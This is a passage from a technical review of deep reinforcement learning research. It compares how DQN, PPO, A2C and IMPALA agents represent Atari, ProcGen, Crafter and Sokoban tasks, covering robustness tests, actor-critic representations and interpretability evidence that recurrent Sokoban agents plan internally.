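These results don't show that learning values makes a network rely on the bricks, because the agents' hyperparameters also differed a good deal. Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its hyperparameters. A2C's learning rate was 14 times QR-DQN's. PPO's discount factor was 0.98 and the others' was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted about a third as much in PPO as in the rest. The A2C and PPO agents learned from 100 games running in parallel, while the DQN and QR-DQN agents learned from a replay buffer of 100,000 steps.

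In an appendix, Beylier and colleagues tested the effect of replay buffer size by training DQN and QR-DQN with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps, using three agents for each size. In DQN, the bricks received about 25% of attention with small buffers and about 60% with large ones. The agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The DQN runs all used the same loss function, so a DQN agent can attend to bricks almost as much as a PPO agent does just because it learns from more recent experience. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, which suggests that another factor contributes there.

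Beylier and colleagues suggest that replay amplifies rare but informative events by letting the agent learn from them many times. This explanation is incomplete, because their DQN draws 32 stored steps for every 4 it plays and so uses each step about eight times on average, whatever the buffer size. A larger buffer makes each batch older and more varied. A hundred steps cover a few seconds of Breakout, in which the wall of bricks hardly changes, while a hundred thousand cover many games, with the wall in every condition from intact to nearly gone. When the wall varies this much within a batch, it becomes a useful predictor of future reward.

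But variety alone doesn't seem to be enough. With 100 parallel games, the A2C and PPO agents probably also saw many different walls in each batch, yet their attention to the bricks stayed low. My best guess is an interaction, in which the value target makes it useful to encode the wall and the varied data let the network learn to do so.

In the labyrinth, by contrast, the Deep SARSA(n) results suggested that the learning target, not the replay buffer, explained the difference. Both results can be right, since the labyrinth result concerns which places a network encodes alike and the other concerns which pixels affect its output. Training Deep SARSA(n) on Breakout would help connect them. If its agents paid little attention to the bricks, the value target alone would not explain DQN's profile.

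### An earlier comparison of seven algorithms

Researchers had the idea of comparing algorithms by more than their scores before attention profiles were introduced. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) released trained agents for seven algorithms and 55 Atari games, with at least three runs of each. Two of the algorithms were policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), three were value-based (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, a version of DQN that gathers experience with hundreds of parallel players), and two were forms of evolutionary search (evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm).

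All seven used DQN's standard network, with small differences near the output, such as Ape-X's two separate fully connected streams. "IMPALA" in this collection therefore refers only to the algorithm, not to the network of the same name.

Such and colleagues looked at the filters in the first convolutional layer, which are easier to interpret than later ones because they act directly on the screen. In the agents trained with gradients, some filters resembled edge detectors, though they were never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs. These agents take the four most recent frames as input, and their weights were larger for the current frame than for the older ones. The evolved agents had less regular filters, and their weights were not larger for the current frame. Evolution strategies included a penalty on large weights, so such a penalty can't by itself explain the pattern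 in the gradient-trained agents. The sharpest contrast in this layer was between gradient-trained and evolved agents, rather than between value-based and policy-gradient methods.

They also trained a classifier to identify, from a single frame, which algorithm's agent had been playing. In 13 games, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five of the games. This is evidence about behaviour, and it shows that agents trained with different algorithms end up in different situations. Differences in skill may explain part of the result, because stronger agents reach later stages of a game and the classifier may have used such signs of skill.

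Agents trained with different algorithms behaved differently in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and must surface now and then for oxygen. In all three runs of A2C, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm, the agent dived to the bottom and shot fish until it ran out of oxygen. The value-based agents played with more sophistication and surfaced to refill. Such and colleagues suggest that methods that search directly for a better policy often get stuck in Seaquest, while methods that learn the value of actions do not. The classifier most often confused the three algorithms that had converged on the poor solution.

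Scores from a later study fit this account. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports typical Seaquest scores of 1,836 for PPO and 951 for IMPALA, compared with 5,916 for DQN and 18,170 for a variant called M-DQN. We can't tell from these scores whether the PPO and IMPALA agents also ran out of oxygen.

A2C thus learns filters similar to DQN's but plays Seaquest like the evolutionary methods, so which algorithms count as similar depends on what the researcher measures.

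### Why "more robust" has no single answer

PPO agents coped with recoloured bricks much better than DQN agents did, but DQN held up better than PPO in the rotation test by Halvagal and colleagues. These results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Beylier and colleagues changed the picture after training and gave the agent no chance to adapt. Halvagal and colleagues compared the scores of agents trained with and without rotated observations, which shows how well each algorithm learns from rotated pictures.

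Experiments by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues pose a more serious challenge to the Breakout result. The researchers altered Atari games in ways that most people find easy to handle, then tested agents trained only on the original versions. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN.

| Game | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | M-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
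| Breakout, original | 123 | 41 | 259 | 284 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 23 | 103 | 261 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 4 | 76 |
| Pong, original | 19 | 5 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, "lazy" opponent | −15 | −13 | −18 | −16 | −15 | 6 |

Making all the bricks red did not hurt DQN's performance, although Beylier and colleagues found that recolouring the bricks ruined it. Among the variants, i-DQN lost more than half its score and M-DQN lost little. The DQN results may conflict partly because Atari agents normally see the game in shades of grey, and two recolourings that look equally drastic to a person can change those shades by very different amounts. The agents also came from different sources and had different training, so the fragility may be specific to one DQN setup. Testing both recolourings on both sets of agents would help explain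 the difference.

Changing the colour of the ball and the paddle reduced PPO's score from 391 to 4, so its tolerance of recoloured bricks doesn't show that it is robust in general. We would expect this from the attention profiles, since A2C and PPO agents attend little to the bricks and must rely on something else. DQN did just as badly, so attending heavily to the bricks doesn't mean that an agent can play without relying on the ball.

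In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The "lazy" opponent stands still while the ball is moving towards the agent, which makes this shortcut useless. Every value-based agent and the PPO agent went from winning to losing heavily, and only IMPALA kept a positive score. *HackAtari* (2024) shows that PPO and C51 agents can learn the altered game when they train on it directly. The shortcut in the task seems to matter more here than the choice between DQN and PPO.

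The format of the input can also determine whether an agent uses this shortcut. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on Pong with several kinds of input. All of them achieved the maximum score of 21 in the original game. Against the lazy opponent, agents that saw the ordinary screen scored about −4, those that saw only the objects on a blank background scored 20, and those that received a list of the objects' properties scored −21.

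Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that architecture affects adaptation more than the algorithm does, because IMPALA and an agent that uses symbolic descriptions of objects did relatively well. Their comparison can't establish this, because their IMPALA agents differed from most of the others in both algorithm and network. Elsewhere they suggest that IMPALA's V-trace correction and distributed data collection, which are features of the algorithm, probably explain its results. The main text also describes PPO's network as the small standard one, but an appendix describes it as an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is correct, PPO's collapse in Pong shows that this type of network doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

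Robustness varies even between closely related algorithms. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) tested A2C and PPO on Atari games with adversarial noise, which consists of small pixel changes designed to mislead the network. A2C tended to do better when the noise was constant. When the noise was intermittent, PPO seemed to recover better between attacks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

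Which agent looks more robust can also depend on whether researchers compare the share of the score each agent loses or the score it has left. Suppose noise reduces one agent's score from 1,000 to 500 and another's from 300 to 270. The second agent loses 10% of its score, compared with 50% for the first, but the first still plays better. Such and colleagues ran into this problem when they added random noise to the screen. The policy-gradient and evolutionary agents lost a smaller share of their scores than the value-based agents, but the value-based agents had higher scores to begin with. When they added noise to the convolutional weights instead, A2C and IMPALA lost the smallest share. The researchers had expected the evolutionary methods to do best, since those methods train by perturbing the weights.

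IMPALA's results in the altered games are ambiguous in the same way. Its average score stayed above that of expert humans, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games in which Blüml, Tatai and colleagues compared agents with people.

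## Differences between the actor and the critic of one agent

Comparing separately trained agents rarely isolates the effect of the learning target. Comparing the actor and critic of a single agent comes closer, because they learn from the same episodes of the same task but have different targets. If each has its own network, we can attribute most of the differences between the networks to their targets.

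This can't replace the comparison between DQN and PPO, because PPO's critic predicts state values and not action values.

### What each network encodes

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents with and without layers shared between the actor and the critic. In the shared version, one network feeds two small output heads. In the separate version, the actor and the critic each have a full network, and the critic affects the actor only through the predictions used in the actor's advantage estimates.

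The experiments used PPO and two of its relatives, PPG and DCPG. PPG, the method from *Phasic Policy Gradient*, alternates PPO training with phases that also train the actor's network to predict values. DCPG is a variant of PPG with delayed value targets. The agents played the 16 ProcGen games, with 200 training levels per game and 25 million steps of training. A second set of experiments used four simulated control tasks from the Brax benchmark, with distracting videos overlaid on the picture.

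To measure what a network encodes, Garcin and colleagues estimated the mutual information between its activations and other quantities:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and it is zero if the two are independent. It includes information that a linear probe could not read. The table shows how the separate PPO networks differed from the shared one in ProcGen.

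| What the activations reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and accepting a defective one ends the episode. The actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and knowing the current one doesn't help predict the next. The critic needs a separate internal state for each possible value, which depends on how many parts are left. That number differs between levels and changes predictably from one step to the next. The critic's encoding doesn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, so an agent that had only this encoding would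 do best to reject everything.

The result for actions is less informative than it looks, because any actor's activations have to determine its action probabilities.

In ProcGen, the separate networks also differed in training, with the critic making nine passes over each batch and the actor making one. The shared network made three. The extra passes could have helped the critic memorise levels. But Garcin and colleagues report that the actor and critic also specialised in Brax, where each made one pass, so the number of passes is unlikely to fully explain the specialisation.

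It would be wrong to conclude that actors don't encode value. Garcin and colleagues also estimated how much of the information available in the observations each network retained. For value, the separate PPO actor retained about 90% and the critic about 94%. For the identity of the level, the figures were 52% and 88%. (These percentages are rough, because the method sometimes underestimates how much information the observations contain.)

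### New levels

An actor that can identify the level can memorise what to do there, which won't help in a level it has never seen. Garcin and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse the agent can do across all levels than on its training levels:

$$\text{gap in average return} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}.$$

Here $Z_A$ stands for the actor's activations, $L$ for the training levels and $|L|$ for their number. All values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. With 200 levels and $D = 10$, the limit is $\sqrt{I(Z_A;L)}$. An actor whose activations identify the level perfectly has $I = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$, so the gap can be at most 2.3. The 20% reduction in the table lowers the limit by about 11%.

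Using separate networks for the actor and critic improved PPO's scores on both training levels and new ones. The improvement wasn't due to having twice as many parameters, because the separate networks also beat a shared network with four times their parameter count.

However, agents that retain less information about the level don't always play better. The separate PPG actor retained about 76% of this information, compared with 65% for the shared PPO network, yet PPG outperformed shared PPO. Garcin and colleagues think PPG benefits from teaching the actor about values with much larger and more varied batches, which favour information that holds across levels. They suggest that whether information holds across levels matters more for the actor than whether it concerns values.

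### The critic's influence on the data

The separate actor carried 37% more information about value than the shared network, even though it was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's advantage estimates might teach the actor's network to extract value, or they might steer the agent towards states where the observations contain more information about value.

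The second explanation fits better, because the observations contained more information about value when the networks were separate. The shared network and the separate actor retained about the same share of the available information, 89% and 90%.

The agents with separate actor and critic networks also played better, which could explain why their observations contained more information about value, since better play takes an agent to different states. Another experiment helps rule out this explanation. Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an additional objective, MICo, which arranges its activations by differences in value. In most cases the observations again contained more information about value, although this time the PPO agent played worse.

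The actor and critic learn from the same data, but comparing them is an imperfect natural experiment because the critic influences which data the agent collects. The same actor network trained with a different critic would have visited different states.

### A critic's knowledge of Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a PPO critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. After training the agent for 10 billion steps, the researchers collected states from 10,000 new episodes. They edited a few details of each state and checked whether the critic ranked the versions as someone who knew the rules would.

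The agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 states, the critic gave the highest value to the version of the state with both the diamond and the pickaxe, ahead of the versions with only one or neither. A random ranking would do this 25% of the time. The critic passed the equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, in 87.7% of states. It also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3% of states.

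Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. This conclusion is too strong if a world model has to predict what each action leads to, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. The critic outputs one number and doesn't take an action as input. It could pass the diamond test by learning that reward tends to follow when a diamond and an iron pickaxe are both present, without predicting any future state.

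A critic could also pass the diamond test without learning that getting the diamond requires the iron pickaxe. If it added 0.5 for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe, it would still rank the version with both first. A better test would check whether the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe.

Naderi and colleagues measured how much nearby water raised the critic's value estimate at different levels of thirst and health. In 82.3% of states, water added the most value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The figure for food was 83.2%. The critic's response to useful objects therefore depends on what the agent needs, not only on whether they are present.

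Other results show that the critic uses the inventory as a shortcut for judging which achievements the agent has completed, since the agent has no memory to keep track of them. Giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the predicted value in both early and late scenes in 89.1% of cases. With stone, the critic typically gives a lower value when the agent has a wood pickaxe, even though the agent needs one to mine the stone. This is presumably because agents with a pickaxe have usually mined some stone already.

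The critic has learned which objects matter for reward and some of the conditions under which they matter. This is more than object detection, but it isn't evidence that the critic can simulate the game. All the main results come from one training run.

### Does the actor know what the critic knows?

Naderi and colleagues tested only the critic's predictions, and a trained PPO actor doesn't use the critic to choose actions. The critic's information may be available to the actor if the two share layers, but an actor with a separate network would have to learn it independently.

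The actor can even move the agent past the position the critic values most. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always next to the wall at the far right, then tested it with an end wall it could walk through. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

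In Crafter, the actor's tendency to walk into lava roughly matches the critic's predictions. The agent ended 69% of its episodes this way, and in 72% of those cases the critic predicted negative future reward just beforehand. Walking into lava ends the episode without losing the agent any reward, whereas starving reduces its reward by 0.1 for each point of health lost. The behaviour stopped when Naderi and colleagues retrained the agent with a penalty of 2 for dying.

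The actor and critic learned from the same rewards, so this agreement doesn't show that the actor uses the critic's knowledge. Researchers could test the actor by making the same edits and recording its action probabilities. If it were just as likely to try to mine the diamond without the pickaxe, it would not be using the rule the critic appears to have learned.

### Enough for value but not for action

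*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen in robot control when a policy has to rely on a representation trained only to predict value. The study used offline, goal-conditioned learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and receives its goal as an input. In each agent, a high-level policy chose a subgoal 25 steps ahead and passed it as a code of ten numbers to a low-level policy, which chose the actions to reach it.

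The standard method learns this code by training a value function, then freezes it. Hyeon and colleagues instead learned the code together with the low-level policy. The table gives success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks, averaged over eight seeds for the first four rows and three for the last two.

| Task | Code learned from values | Code learned with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 0.26 | 0.42 |
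| Three cubes | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Four cubes | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Scene | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Cubes, from images | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Scene, from images | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The gaps were smaller with noisier training data (for example, 0.25 against 0.29 for two cubes). The value-based code still did much worse in the cube tasks when Hyeon and colleagues supplied perfect subgoals, so poor subgoals don't explain the results. The value function also seemed sound, since its predictions rose reliably along the best route to the goal.

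A simple example shows why a code can be good for value and bad for action. Suppose an agent on a number line can step left or right, and its goal is one step away. The distance to the goal is enough to predict the value exactly, but it doesn't tell the agent which way to go. Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if

$$I(A;G \mid S,Z) = 0,$$

which means that once we know the state $S$ and the code $Z$, the full goal $G$ tells us nothing more about the best action $A$.

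A test of this idea used a 4 × 4 grid with two movable cubes, small enough to calculate every quantity exactly. Among more than 2,000 possible codes, success depended much more on how well a code preserved information about actions than on how well it preserved value. A code containing only the directions to the cube and the goal lost a lot of information about value but almost none about the best action, and it tended to succeed. A code containing only distances preserved value perfectly but left the best move uncertain.

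This problem is specific to state values. When Hyeon and colleagues learned the code from action values, which DQN learns, the success rate was 0.42 with two cubes and 0.32 with three, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 for the policy's own code. They also froze the code learned from action values, so freezing can't be the main reason the code learned from state values did so badly.

### Sharing layers as a design choice

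Some PPO agents share layers between the actor and the critic, while others use separate networks. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks because a policy that shares the critic's detailed knowledge of each training task may fail on new tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, notes that sharing saves computation but that either loss can dominate. The shared features may suit value prediction but not the policy if the critic's loss dominates, and poor value predictions can destabilise training if the actor's does.

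The effect of sharing layers between the actor and the critic also depends on the task. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Atari games and measured the rank of the last hidden layer, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe 99% of the variation in its activations. In two games with frequent rewards, sharing kept the rank fairly low but prevented the worst failures. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the rank collapse, along with the agent's performance. When a policy's rank collapses, most units in the layer stop responding and the agent's action probabilities become nearly the same in every state.

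To check that rare rewards were responsible, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, one of the games where sharing had helped, and found that sharing then did harm. The same algorithm can therefore produce a varied representation or almost none, depending on how often the task gives rewards and whether the critic's errors reach the actor's layers.

The weight of the value loss should matter for the same reason, but Garcin et al. and Naderi et al. both used 0.5, and neither reports testing other weights.

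Probing results can therefore differ considerably even when the algorithm is the same. Three researchers could measure how much a PPO agent in ProcGen encodes about its level, one in a shared network, one in a separate actor and one in a separate critic, and get quite different results. Each could accurately call their result a finding about PPO, so a report needs to state which network the researcher examined, whether the actor and critic shared layers, and how heavily the value loss was weighted.

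## Planning found inside agents trained with one algorithm

The best evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan comes from a small family of Sokoban-playing agents, all trained with the IMPALA algorithm. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The usual research version has four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

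"Planning" here means decision-time planning, in which an agent forms candidate sequences of actions, predicts their consequences and uses those predictions to choose its next move. MuZero, a game-playing agent, plans because its designers gave it a search procedure and a learned model of the game. The Sokoban agents have neither built in, so any planning they do must happen in their networks' activations.

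### More time to think

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed the DRC, or Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It consists of recurrent layers whose memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board. The layers run several times before each action, and each run is called a tick. If $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at step $t$ and $s$ is the memory, each tick computes

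$$s_{t,n} = f_\theta(i_t, s_{t,n-1}), \qquad n = 1, \dots, N,$$

and the agent chooses its action after the last tick. The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks. No part of the network is built to simulate the game or search through moves.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning agent to cope with new levels, learn from relatively few examples, and do better with more time to think. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels after a billion training steps. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. To give the agent more time to think, the researchers held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percentage points.

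The choice of network greatly affected performance even with the algorithm fixed. A recurrent network with the same arrangement of layers and ticks, but without a memory laid out like the board, solved only 74% of levels. A smaller network of that kind did not perform better when given thinking time.

*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) replicated the DRC result. Six thinking steps raised the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Of all these levels, 6.9% went from failed to solved and 2.2% went from solved to failed. On levels the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without them, and the last box earlier. This fits the idea that, without the extra steps, the agent rushes an easy box onto a target and blocks the rest.

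This agent also seems to gain time to plan by walking in circles. It sometimes does this without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of the circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and about three quarters of them disappear if the agent first has to stand still for six steps. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced circles with an equal number of enforced pauses, the agent behaved exactly as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

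These results show that the network's computation improves as it runs, but not that it is planning, because a network that slowly settled on a good rule of thumb would also benefit from extra time. Researchers had to examine the network's internals to distinguish between the two.

### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They tested a DRC(3,3) agent that they had trained with the IMPALA algorithm for 250 million steps. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

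They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, and probed for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the level ended.

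The smallest linear probes each received the 32 activations at a single square of a single layer. For box pushes at the second layer, their F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four directions. A probe that received only the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the other. That baseline is easy to beat because one square of the board contains no information about its surroundings. With a 3 × 3 patch, the scores were about 0.93 from the activations and 0.41 from the raw board.

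Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes trained to predict the action a given number of steps ahead did only a little better than their baseline, despite having 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The plan is more like a map with directions marked on its squares than a list of moves.

To test whether the map improves with more computation, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and read the map after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the map's predictions became steadily more accurate. The board had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

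Handmade levels showed what the extra computation does. In these levels, a tempting first push puts a box straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, but cuts off another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three when it was 14 squares long. In the examples Bush and colleagues examined, the planned route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent changed its planned first push when the route reached the entrance. We would expect a search to behave this way, and a fixed rule of thumb would not easily explain it.

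The maps also suggest that the agent searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and that it sometimes reassigns a box to another target when the first route turns out to be blocked. This is the main evidence for the second condition, that the agent evaluates its plans. It is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions because it comes mostly from researchers interpreting individual levels by eye.

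### Changing the plan

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the map and watched what the agent did. A probe learns a vector $w_k$ for each value $k$ of a concept. To make the agent represent square $(x,y)$ as having that value, they added the vector to the activations there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Each test level had a short route and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. The edit added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step, and an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. It counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each type of edit was tested on 200 levels, and the table gives average success rates for vectors from five trained probes and five random ones of similar size.

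| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often on the agent's route, but their success rates varied widely. At the third layer, the standard deviation across the five vectors was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have done much better than the average.

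Much of the effect comes from closing off the short route. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, which close it off, success fell, and the drop was larger for the agent's route than for the box's. But this can't explain all of the effect, because they marked only the first square of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the map itself and then followed it.

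The agent's plans also develop alongside its ability to benefit from thinking time. Among copies of the agent saved every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, those with more accurate maps gained more from thinking time. This is only a correlation, since many things improve together during training, but it fits the results of the edits.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. They studied a DRC(3,3) trained with IMPALA for two billion steps. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid laid out like the board. They inspected every channel and found 59 that mark routes, which they call path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high activation on a square means the agent intends to push a box right from that square.

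Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, because a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing the information in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

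The network builds its routes with convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The finished plan consists of high activations on squares 1 to 4 of the "box right" channel. In a simplified version, the network first activates square 1, because it holds the box, and square 4, because it is next to the target. Extension kernels then complete the route by spreading activation forwards from square 1 to square 2 and backwards from square 4 to square 3.

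Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which makes the route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values back along it, which erases its last few squares and lets another route grow. In one large handmade level, a route growing back from the target ran into a dead end. The network erased the route back to an earlier junction and found the correct path from there. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the planned route went straight through it.

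Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when the plan had faded sharply next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that negative values also have other functions in short-term channels.

The agent uses inhibition between channels to choose between routes. If a box could go either down or right, the channels for those two directions inhibit each other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the other. Deleting the connections between two such channels left both routes active.

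They also used their explanation to fix the network's failure on a type of zigzag level when the grid is larger than 15 × 15. The network fails there because activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 × 25. This result supports their explanation, since a wrong one would probably not have led to a working fix.

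This mechanism supplies much of what was missing for the second condition. The kernels encode where a push will move a box, so they amount to part of a model of the game. The network uses that model to reject impossible routes, which the world-model theorem does not guarantee.

The network evaluates routes rather narrowly, though. It mostly checks whether a route is possible and then commits to the first one that connects, which is usually the shortest. But when Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a head start on two routes, so that both were two squares from completion, it chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7. The training reward penalised every step, but the path channels do not seem to represent this penalty. The researchers suggest that the critic represents it instead, by counting the active squares.

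The agent has been described as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that it searches internally is good, but the account of the agent is incomplete. It doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism in four more DRC networks trained from different seeds. Using an automatic method to label channels, they identified between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and mutual inhibition between directions was visible in most of the networks. But all five networks used the same training setup, so the results don't show whether another algorithm would lead to the same mechanism.

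### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues varied the network and the game but not the algorithm. They trained the main agent with IMPALA, according to an appendix to their paper, and used the same training scheme for the others.

The researchers first tried two shapes of DRC, one with a single layer and nine ticks, and the other with nine layers and a single tick. The second is close to a standard recurrent network, since it does no extra computation between actions. Both agents encoded the two planning concepts, improved their plans when held still, and changed their routes when the researchers edited those plans. The one-layer agent solved 84.9% of unseen levels, compared with 94.2% for the nine-layer agent. Extra thinking time let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent.

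More surprisingly, a residual network with 24 blocks and no memory between steps seems to build a new plan at every step as information passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and their predictions of the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. Edits also redirected this agent, though the researchers had to make the vectors four times as large. The edits worked well even at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network forms a rough plan there and refines it later, but they call these results preliminary.

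They also trained a DRC(3,3) agent on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player eats food and avoids ghosts. They found little sign of the original movement concept, but had more success with a version limited to the next 16 steps, a limit they chose after some experimentation. The decoded routes mostly formed connected paths, often towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. But the predictions were less accurate than in Sokoban, and they made no edits to test whether the agent used these routes.

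### A PPO agent that forages

The most comparable study of PPO uses a different game, a different network and weaker tests. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96 × 96 grid. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The researchers trained agents with PPO, using a recurrent network of 512 units that lacks the DRC's map-like memory.

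In a new arena, the agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of food patch and found that they favoured patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. This is good evidence of memory. The agents may have planned their trips, or they may have learned to move towards some remembered places and away from others.

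The evidence from the network's activations is similarly ambiguous. A linear decoder predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline based on the agent's average displacement. But an agent at the eastern edge of the arena can only go west or stay near the edge, so knowing its current position helps predict its future one. Comparing the decoder with one given the agent's true position and recent movements would show whether the activations contain any further information about where the agent will go.

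The Sokoban probes also predict behaviour, and on their own they would be open to the same objection. Bush and colleagues answered it by editing the plan and showing that the agent followed the new one. The argument for planning in ForageWorld rests on decoding and behaviour. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mostly describe "planning-like" behaviour, although they also say their agents' representations support planning.

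It also isn't clear how much of the result is due to PPO. Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave the network an additional output and trained it to report the agent's position relative to its starting point. When they removed this objective but kept PPO, a linear decoder recovered the position no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. They conclude that PPO's objective alone did not teach the network to encode position.

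### Predicting an agent's next moves

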